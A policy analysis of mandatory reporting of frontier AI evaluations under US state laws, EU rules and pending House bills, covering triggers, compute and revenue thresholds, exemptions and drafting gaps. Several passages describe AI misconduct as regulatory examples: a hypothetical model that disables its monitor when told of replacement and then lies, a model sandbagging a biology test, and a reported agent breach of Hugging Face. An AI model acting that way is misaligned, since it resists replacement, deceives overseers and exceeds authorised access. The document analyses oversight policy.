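# Mandatory Reporting of Frontier AI Evaluations: Exemptions, Penalties and Reviewing Capacity

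## What frontier AI evaluation reporting is and which laws require it

Frontier AI evaluation reporting is the disclosure of test results for the most capable AI models, either to a public authority or to the public. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, and statutes usually identify one by the computing power used to train it. Developers test these models for dangerous abilities before release, and for some years each developer chose how much of the results to publish. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require some of this disclosure. The US Congress has not passed a similar requirement, though several bills before it would create one.

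An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, and the evaluation result is the finding. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a public body, the public or both. Companies bound by this duty are called covered developers. An incident is an event such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it) or a developer's loss of control over a model. The distinction between results and incidents matters because most of the laws set different recipients and deadlines for each.

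### What a test finds, and who knows first

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a person with no laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen. It recruits sixty such people, randomly assigns them to two groups of thirty, and has both groups attempt the same laboratory tasks, using a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. Both groups may search the internet, but only one may also question the model. Testers call the difference between the two groups' success rates "uplift".

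If three people in a trial succeed without the model and nine succeed with it, that is a reason to worry and to run a bigger trial, but it isn't proof. Even if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). The result also depends on which version of the model the volunteers had, since a version that refuses half their questions will help them less than the same model with its safeguards off. Trials of this kind are slow and expensive, so developers also use quicker substitutes, such as written questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. A model can do well on those and still be unable to guide a beginner through the lab work. An official who is told only that there was "no significant uplift" therefore learns very little. The official also needs the numbers, the model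 version and some account of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

The developer has all of this first because it controls everything the test requires. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, Kodama and Chen (2026) list what evaluators should have under the EU's Code of Practice: access to the model, which may extend to its internal signals and to versions with few safeguards; documentation, including earlier results; computing power and engineering help; and enough time before release, with a recommended minimum of twenty business days. An outside evaluator can get hardly any of that unless the developer grants it. The US government's testers, who work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rely on agreements with developers to see unreleased models. CSIS's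 *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, records that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, California's statute relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the claims. Those bodies may do less checking than the statute permits.

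### The chain from test to sanction

A reporting regime needs seven things to protect people, and a failure in one can undo the rest: a test, a trigger, a filing, limits on withholding, review, action and sanctions. The developer has to run the test. A trigger, meaning the fact or event that starts the duty to report and the time limit for meeting it, has to occur. The developer then has to file the result without withholding so much that the filing becomes meaningless. Someone at the reviewing body, the authority that receives the reports, has to read the filing, and someone with legal power has to act on it. A developer that skips its part has to expect a sanction.

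The sixty-person trial could fail at any of these points. Where a law requires developers to report results but not to run tests, a developer that fears bad results can choose not to test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, has a version of this gap. It would require every frontier developer to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, but only those it conducted under its "frontier AI framework", the document that describes how it manages such risks. Only the larger developers would have to write a framework, so a small developer without one might have nothing to publish.

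If release triggers the reporting duty, a developer can use a model internally for six months without having to report on that period, unless the law covers internal use separately. It can file the report on its own website, where no official has a duty to read it. It can redact the success rates on the ground that they would encourage a terrorist, perhaps correctly, and leave the reader with only a conclusion. The agency may have the full figures but no staff who can interpret a success rate of nine out of thirty. An official who understands the figures but cannot delay a release can do little more than write a letter. And if the fine for not reporting is less than a month's delay would cost, the company saves money by not reporting.

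Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps from test to action works 90% of the time, independently of the others. A dangerous finding then leads to action with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Perfecting any one step raises this only to 0.59, but if one step works only 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.06. These invented figures are not estimates, partly because real failures will not be independent (a developer that files late probably also redacts heavily). The calculation omits sanctions because they act mostly beforehand, through what a developer expects to happen if it does not test or file.

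Legislators sometimes limit how reports can be used so that developers will disclose more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a second pending bill, would bar federal, state and local governments from using a developer's reports to regulate it or to bring an enforcement action against it. Agencies could still use a report to respond to or prevent a danger, and to enforce the reporting duty itself. The argument for the bar is that a company will describe a frightening result more fully if the description cannot be used as evidence against it. But an official who learns from a report that a developer's safeguards are poor would have to establish the same fact from other evidence before penalising anyone for it. Whether the bar is worthwhile depends on how much developers would otherwise hide, and there is no experience with frontier models yet to settle that.

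### From an executive order to state law

The United States first imposed a reporting duty of this kind through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. Companies training models above a computing threshold had to keep the Commerce Department informed of their training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its failings. Until official testing guidance was ready, companies had to report results on a list of subjects, the first of which was whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons. On that subject, the order covered only tests a company had already conducted,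 so a company that had not tested for this risk had no results to report.

The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but the duty depended on an executive order that a later president could revoke. The state reporting duties that followed rest on statutes, which are harder to remove.

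California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute (AEI) study of the three statutes, treats all of them as enacted law. CSIS reports that a requirement to hire an independent evaluator was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped from the final text, and that the first version of RAISE had the same requirement until fierce opposition led to its removal. California and New York now require developers only to disclose whether they used an independent evaluator, while Illinois requires them to use one.

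The federal government has instead relied on voluntary measures. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, the White House briefly considered making review before release compulsory. According to CSIS, the order it issued in June gave companies only a voluntary way to offer the government early access. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it creates no legal duty to report evaluation results.

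Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, when CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which would require developers to test their models and be open about the findings. The two bills with the most developed reporting duties were both still in the House as of the latest available information. GovInfo's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the official record, lists one as H.R. 9477, introduced on 25 June. Its sponsor is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows it with the Energy and Commerce Committee.

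The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has not advanced procedurally since Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July after splitting up a 269-page discussion draft. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the package might reach a floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats then won the House in the midterm elections. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November, which would let stronger state laws stand, but had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico story that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The July version is therefore the only one with statutory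 wording to examine, and it may never come to a vote. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

### The regimes in December 2026

The table lists evaluation results and incidents in separate columns. The incident deadlines for California, New York and Europe come from Kodama and Chen. The federal entries describe the two bills as introduced.

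| Regime | Status | Who reports | Evaluation results: what, to whom, by when | Incidents: what, to whom, by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties for large ones | Large developers publish summaries of risk assessments and their results at or before release, and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries on internal use every three months | Critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
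| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, on lines close to California's | Publication at release, much as in California | Safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | Frontier developers | Published safety framework, with compulsory outside evaluation | Safety incidents to the state |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of the most compute-intensive general-purpose models; the Code covers those that signed it | A Model Report to the European AI Office by the time the model reaches the market | Serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, according to the harm |
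| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Pending in the House; revision under way | Frontier developers, in three tiers of size | Results published at or before release; large developers also send the Commerce Department summaries on internal use every three months | Critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours; to law enforcement within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
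| AI Incident Reporting Act | Pending in the House | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | No general duty, but certain dangerous capabilities go to the Commerce Department within 7 days | Loss-of-control behaviour, weight theft and near misses to the Commerce Department within 7 days, or sooner if harm is imminent |

The EU's Code of Practice describes in detail how a company can comply with the AI Act, and signing it is optional. A company that declines, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does. Under the FRONTIER Act, the top tier of developers would also answer to an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to assess a developer's risk management. The organization would have to report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six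 months, so that the developer could not see a bad assessment first and negotiate over it.

### Why results and incidents go to different places

The American statutes mainly require developers to publish evaluation results, in a transparency report that they post on their websites when they release a model. Developers must report incidents to a named authority within hours or days. California receives evaluation results directly only through the summaries on internal use, which can be three months old when they arrive. Under the European arrangement, developers also send results to a regulator in the Model Report.

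The split is sensible because an incident happens at a definite time, and a quick report may help somebody limit the damage. An evaluation result such as nine out of thirty is a matter of degree and may change when the testers repeat the trial. If developers had to report every provisional number immediately, they would overwhelm the reviewing body. Testers also deliberately set up situations designed to make a model deceive its operators. If each deception they elicited counted as an incident, the developers that tested hardest would look the most dangerous. California therefore excludes deceptive behaviour that appears in evaluations meant to elicit it, as Kodama and Chen note, and the FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion.

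A breach in July 2026 showed how such an exclusion could exempt a real incident from reporting. During an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking skill, an autonomous agent built on the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) discusses the breach alongside another pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so on a plain reading either limit would have excluded it, even though the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

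The FRONTIER Act would probably do better, because its testing exclusion applies only to deception. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident wherever it happens, though the bill doesn't define the phrase, and a developer could argue that an agent pursuing the goal of its test was never out of control. California's definition is narrower, because it counts loss of control or unauthorised access to weights only if the event leads to death or injury. A developer whose model weights were stolen would therefore owe the state no incident report on that ground until someone was hurt. The EU's Code calls for a report of the same theft within five days.

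The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to treating evaluation results as incidents. Its list of "reportable activity" includes capabilities that could materially help someone to mount serious cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, even if no attack occurs. A developer that concluded from a sixty-person trial that its model gave beginners that kind of help would have seven days to inform the Secretary of Commerce, whether or not it planned a release. The bill also covers near misses, where serious harm was likely and only luck or somebody else's conduct prevented it. Its testing exclusion is also tighter, applying only if the behaviour came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour is not indicative of what the model would do in deployment. The developer makes the initial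 judgement about whether that last condition is met.

Seven days is a short time to report a finding as uncertain as nine out of thirty. The duty begins when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable capability exists, and a cautious company could reasonably decide to rerun the trial with three hundred people before concluding that it does. The bill partly addresses this by accepting incomplete first reports and requiring supplements later, but a developer could still delay its report by being slow to accept its own results.

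Other proposals in Washington are similar. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would require developers to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities, loss of control and failed safeguards. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would also expand incident reporting, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. The revision's text has not been published, so people outside the drafting cannot yet tell whether a test result alone would trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline.

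## Which developers and models are covered

The reporting duties in force or proposed in Congress apply to a small number of companies. Legislators select them by the computing power used to train a model, the developer's size, or what the model can do. Most American laws and bills combine computing power with company size.

### Compute, company size and capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the usual American threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can calculate this before training starts, so it knows by then whether the law will apply.

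Capability is closer to what legislators care about, but developers can learn what a model is capable of only by testing it. A law that applied only to models proved dangerous in tests would give developers another reason not to test. The AI Incident Reporting Act partly avoids this problem because the Commerce Department would designate the covered developers first.

In the European Union, training compute determines by default which models are covered, but officials can make exceptions. Kodama and Chen write that a company deploying a model in the EU that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train must meet the AI Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The office can also designate a model below that threshold, according to CSIS, so a small model with alarming test results can still come under the full rules.

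Company size is a weak indicator of what a model can do. Legislators use it, usually measured by revenue, to spare firms that would struggle to pay for audits and compliance staff.

| Regime | Compute threshold | Company-size threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, for the stricter duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million, as in California |
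| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for safety duties; 10²³ for documentation and copyright duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue and AI spending, in tiers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of training compute at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

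The Illinois entry is an inference. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes. CSIS also notes that all three laws use the same figure of 50 deaths in defining a catastrophe. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate, had the same two thresholds as California's law.

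California's statute, as Kodama and Chen quote it, requires any "frontier developer" to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but only a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework. CSIS instead describes the revenue figure as a condition of being covered at all. The statute's wording should settle the point, so a Californian frontier developer with no revenue must still report such incidents.

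The American compute threshold (10²⁶ operations) is ten times the European one (10²⁵), which makes a large difference to how many models are covered. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS. These are outside estimates, and developers seldom publish their training compute, so the real number above the American threshold is probably higher.

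### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act's base tier covers every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Two higher tiers depend on money, and developers in them must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

| Tier | Test, over the preceding 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond training compute | Transparency report at release; critical safety incident reports |
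| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending | Published safety framework; annual independent audit; registration with the Commerce Department; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization |

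Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, defends the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary. Their extra duty would not begin until a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first verification organization with room to take on a client. If the department licensed none, companies in the top tier would have no more duties than those in the large tier.

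Developers would add up their own and their affiliates' revenue and spending on the first day of each month, so a company could not avoid coverage by putting its laboratory in a separate subsidiary. However, the U.S. House of Representatives text defines affiliates only as companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this would leave out a parent that owns a laboratory directly. It looks like a drafting error, since the purpose of including affiliates is clear, but a company with little revenue of its own and a rich parent would have reason to argue for the literal reading.

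Suppose a laboratory has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and, over the past three years, has had $30 million in revenue and spent $8 billion on AI development. The bill's large tier requires both a minimum revenue and a minimum level of spending. The laboratory has spent eight times the minimum, but its revenue is too low. It is therefore exempt from the requirements for a published framework, an annual audit, registration and quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. It must still publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend its model in an emergency.

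A laboratory without a framework might have no risk results to publish, so its transparency report could contain little more than the model's languages, release date and intended uses. If it kept the model for its own researchers, it would not have to publish a transparency report.

An earlier version of the bill would have been more lenient toward this laboratory. Roll Call reported that the discussion draft of June 2026 placed developers in its large tier if they had earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Congress moves at tech pace* called the resulting gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion by the commentary's account and had a website of about 320 words. According to the commentary, the July text closed the loophole, partly through the new spending test.

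That is right about the base tier, which has no revenue floor, but wrong about the spending test, because a second condition joined by "and" can only remove companies from a tier. The large tier widened because the revenue threshold fell from $500 million in one year to $50 million over three. If the bill required either test instead of both, the $8 billion laboratory would have to write a framework and hire an auditor. Few companies would be covered by mistake, since each would already have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

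If the laboratory started selling $5 million a month, its three-year revenue would pass $50 million in the fifth month, assuming none of the original $30 million had dropped out of the window. It would then join the large tier and have 90 days to publish a framework. A laboratory that intends to sell nothing until it has built a far more capable model could stay in the base tier for years, during the period when outsiders know least about it.

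The other regimes would treat the same laboratory differently. California would require it to report incidents but not to have a framework. If it deployed the model in the EU, it would have to meet all the safety duties, because the EU has no revenue test. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover it, because it had not earned $500 million from the system, the revenue threshold Broadband Breakfast describes.

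### What a compute threshold misses

Developers can make a small model unusually capable through distillation, which means training it on a larger model's outputs. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a "teacher" model. The company then trains a "student" with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the teacher generated. By the rule of thumb, training the student takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating the teacher's trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁴ more, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is about a twelfth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and is also below the European threshold.

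The student will usually be weaker than its teacher overall, though it may come close on a narrow subject. The FRONTIER Act requires transparency reports only for frontier models, even from developers in the top tier. A company could therefore keep the teacher in-house, sell only the student and never have to publish a transparency report about either. A company in the large tier would still have to summarise the teacher's internal risks for the Commerce Department, while one in the base tier would only have to report incidents.

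An earlier version of RAISE had a separate test for distilled models, which covered those that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks the drafters were responding to the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. It suggests that the clause was dropped because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful, which a rule about distillation alone would not cover.

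The FRONTIER Act mentions models trained on another model's outputs only in its section on emergency orders. If the Secretary suspended a model, the order would also apply to any models the developer trained on its outputs afterwards. The Act has no similar clause extending the reporting duties to those models.

Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 offers a more promising approach. It would cover a model that used more than $5 million of compute if the developer had spent over $100 million on compute for its models in the previous twelve months. The bill would therefore cover a cheap student model that came out of an expensive research programme, whatever technique was used to make it. It would not cover an outsider who copied the teacher model's abilities by querying it over the internet.

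Compute used at run time is harder to fit into a threshold. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a user who runs it fifty times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The training compute has not changed, and the developer may have tested only single attempts. Repetition helps most where answers are easy to check, as with software attacks, which either work or don't. It helps much less in biology, where each check may take weeks in a laboratory.

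The FRONTIER Act's training threshold counts reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. But no training threshold can measure how much computing a customer will use to run the finished model. Lowering the threshold would bring more models under the reporting rules but would not solve this problem. It would be better to require developers to disclose how many attempts and how much computing their tests allowed.

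### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, the developer has published for anyone to download. The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for such models. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, so the developer must produce a transparency report. A developer that first offers a model only through its own servers and later publishes the weights must produce a second report if the change requires a new risk assessment. Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model counts as a systemic risk.

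Incident reporting for open-weight models becomes difficult after release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for users who ask about pathogens, but it cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy. The FRONTIER Act starts the 72-hour incident deadline when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. For an open-weight model, that might not happen until the developer reads about the incident in the news. Theft of the weights is otherwise among the clearest reportable incidents, but the category no longer applies once the weights are public.

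Outsiders could fill part of this gap. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit an incident report, but it would require the Commerce Department to review only those from developers. Companies that signed Europe's Code of Practice must tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents, a modest duty that suits open-weight models better.

It is also unclear whether someone who modifies a downloaded model becomes a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and spends a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards. On a broad reading, the start-up has made a frontier model and owes reports, but so would thousands of hobbyists who had done nothing risky. On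 a narrow reading, the start-up owes nothing because it never trained a frontier model, even though it made one more dangerous. The narrow reading seems likelier to prevail, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on having trained the model.

An emergency order would not help much with copies of a model already in circulation. It would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them, so an unconnected person with a modified copy would be free to keep using it.

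Revenue tests work particularly badly for open-weight developers because giving a model away brings in little money. A well-funded laboratory that publishes its weights may have less control over its model than any other developer and still stay in the lowest tier.

### Exempting small firms

The case for exempting small firms rests on fixed costs. If a framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost an assumed $3 million a year, they would take 30% of the revenue of a firm earning $10 million and 0.03% of the revenue of one earning $10 billion. Such a burden could discourage new competitors and leave frontier AI to the companies that already dominate it. Revenue is also somewhat related to risk, since more customers means more people who could misuse the model.

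The United States has tried a size exemption like this in accounting law. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor examine them. Regulators applied it first to larger companies and delayed it for those with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million.

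Some firms deliberately stayed below that threshold. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that exempt firms invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, also found that firms held down their float. His results also give some support to the exemption, because compliance made reported earnings more conservative but, on balance, lowered the market value of small firms.

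AI developers would have less reason to shrink. An extra audit was a serious expense for a company worth $75 million. The laboratory in the example spends about $2.7 billion a year, so the assumed $3 million would be about 0.1% of its budget. It is unlikely to turn away customers to save that, but it might do so to keep its safety framework and its investors' names private, since the large tier would require it to disclose both. A three-year total is at least harder to manipulate than a share value on a single date.

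Limiting training compute is a more practical way for developers to stay below the threshold. A developer approaching 10²⁶ operations could stop training early and make up some of the lost capability through distillation or more compute at run time. This would also be hard to detect, because only developers in the large tier have to register, and officials would have no list of smaller ones to check.

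The fixed-cost argument is a good reason to exempt firms that cannot afford an audit, but revenue is a poor measure of what a firm can afford. A laboratory that can raise and spend $8 billion can pay an auditor before it has any customers. The damage from stolen weights or a loss of control also does not depend on how much the model has earned. A spending test without a revenue test would protect small firms and still cover such a laboratory.

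A spending threshold would not identify every dangerous model either. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. An earlier version of SB 53 partly addressed this problem. It would have required California's attorney general to propose a response to the legislature if he found that poorly funded developers could create substantial catastrophic risk. Only a new law could have made those developers "large developers", and legislators later dropped the clause. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the Act's thresholds but never lower them, so a small model that turned out to be dangerous would stay outside the reporting rules until Congress changed the law.

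## What triggers a report and what it must contain

A developer covered by one of these laws has to report only after a triggering event. Legislators have used four kinds of trigger: the release of a model, a set date, a dangerous test result, and harm. The choice of trigger largely determines how long a company can wait before telling officials about a worrying finding.

### Release, calendar, result and harm

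Release is the easiest trigger to enforce because everyone can see it happen, and it comes just as the public is first exposed to the model. But it misses the months of internal use beforehand, when someone may also try to steal the model. Developers also have some latitude over what counts as release. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, giving outsiders access does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a hundred outside testers could use it for weeks before a report was due.

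A release trigger also does not cover what developers learn later. The same bill requires a new transparency report only for a new model or a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how the developer deploys the model. If tests in September showed that a model released in June was more dangerous than previously thought, those results alone would not require the developer to correct its June report.

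If reports are due on fixed dates, developers cannot choose when to report, and a missing report is obvious. With quarterly reports, a finding goes unreported for about six weeks on average and three months at most. But most reports will contain little of interest, so a reader can easily miss an important one.

If a test result triggers the duty to report, officials can learn of it within days, when they may still be able to influence whether and how the developer releases the model. But outsiders cannot see the result, and whether the duty applies usually depends on the developer's own interpretation of it.

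Harm is harder to dispute than a test result, though investigators may struggle to trace an attack to a particular model. Harm works well enough as a reporting trigger for stolen weights or a hacking campaign. But a report of a biological attack could come after many people had died, so harm alone is a poor trigger for that risk.

### One dangerous result under four regimes

Suppose a company's tests show on 1 March that its unreleased model has crossed the bioweapons threshold in the company's own safety framework. Staff keep using the model internally while engineers add safeguards, and the company releases it on 1 June. The company earns enough to count as a large developer under every American definition, sells in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. Assume too that both federal bills have become law and the Commerce Department has done everything needed to put them into effect.

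| Regime | Due before release | Due at release on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Possibly a mention in the next quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the assessment and its result, on the company's website |
| EU Code of Practice | Nothing because of the result itself | A Model Report to the European AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Possibly a mention in the next quarterly summary to the Commerce Department | The assessment and its result, on the company's website |
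| AI Incident Reporting Act | A report to the Secretary of Commerce by 8 March | Nothing new, apart from supplements to the first report |

The California entry includes "possibly" because the quarterly summary covers catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. The company could leave out a bioweapons result by arguing that it concerns outside users, who don't yet have access. That argument is weak if hundreds of employees can question the model, since one of them might misuse it, but the statute lets the company make the first judgement. The timing also varies, since a company that files at the end of each calendar quarter would have to file on 31 March, while one that filed on 28 February could wait until late May.

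In Europe, the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold, so officials would probably know by March that the model existed. The company need not disclose the bioweapons result until it submits the Model Report. The Code also allows the company up to fifteen more business days to submit the full report if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version by the release date. The AI Office might then receive the complete evidence about three weeks after the model's release.

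The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries have the same gap as those under California's law. The summary of the bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan says large developers must report catastrophic risk from their models, "including internal use". The bill itself tells the Commerce Department to set up a channel for reports on any catastrophic risk from a model, but requires developers to send only a summary of the risks from internal use.

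An independent verification organization would also assess the roughly five companies in the top tier. If it determined that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer held, it would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department and the company. The bill lists "emergent model capabilities" as one possible reason for such a change. If the organization made that determination on 20 March, the department would have its report by 27 March. However, the company has to give the organization information only on request. If the organization never asked about the new model, it might say nothing until its next six-monthly report.

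Only the AI Incident Reporting Act makes the finding itself a reason to report, so the company would have to give the Secretary of Commerce a description of the capability by 8 March. The sponsor's office said in a press release, reprinted by the Gladewater Mirror, that the country lacked a formal mechanism "to learn when something goes wrong", but the bill also requires reports of findings when nothing has gone wrong.

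The company might still dispute that it had any such knowledge on 1 March. Developers sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold because they cannot rule out that it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Incident Reporting Act refers to capabilities that "could materially enable" weapons development, and "could" probably covers such a precaution. A cautious lawyer would report it, but a less cautious one would point out that the developer must know or reasonably believe that the capability exists, which is different from being unable to rule it out.

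The Secretary would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The limit for other reports is 30 days, but it refers to reports "submitted under paragraph (2)", which in that subsection are the supplements. Read literally, a first report of a dangerous capability that posed no imminent risk would not go to Congress until the company added to it. This is probably a drafting error.

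### Why the 72-hour duty would probably miss the result

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting duty applies to a "critical safety incident", and none of the bill's categories covers a test showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen. After such a test, the company still has exclusive control of the weights, nobody has been hurt, and the model has not escaped its operators' control or deceived anyone. The Commerce Department could ask for more detail in incident reports by regulation, but the bill doesn't let it add new kinds of incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Secretary add categories.

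Test results are often too provisional for a 72-hour reporting duty, but the bill doesn't replace it with a slower one. A result that is too uncertain to report within three days may be clear after three weeks, but the company wouldn't have to report it until its next quarterly summary or model release.

Deceptive behaviour can be an incident, but the bill excludes deception seen in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". Suppose testers tell a model that the company plans to replace it, then give it a chance to switch off the software that monitors it. The model does so in 40 of 100 runs and lies about it afterwards. The company would not have to file an incident report, even if the testers had good evidence that the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. Experiments like this are the main way researchers look for such behaviour, so the exclusion removes much of the early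 evidence the government could get.

The exclusion may not cover all misbehaviour in tests. If a model deliberately gave wrong answers in a biology test to hide what it knew, the deception could count as an incident because the test was designed to measure knowledge. This would give developers a reason to describe their tests so broadly that almost any misbehaviour was something the test was meant to elicit. The AI Incident Reporting Act's tighter exclusion is better, but its condition about behaviour in deployment is harder to apply, because researchers often disagree about whether a model was behaving naturally or had recognised that it was being tested.

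### The incentive not to test

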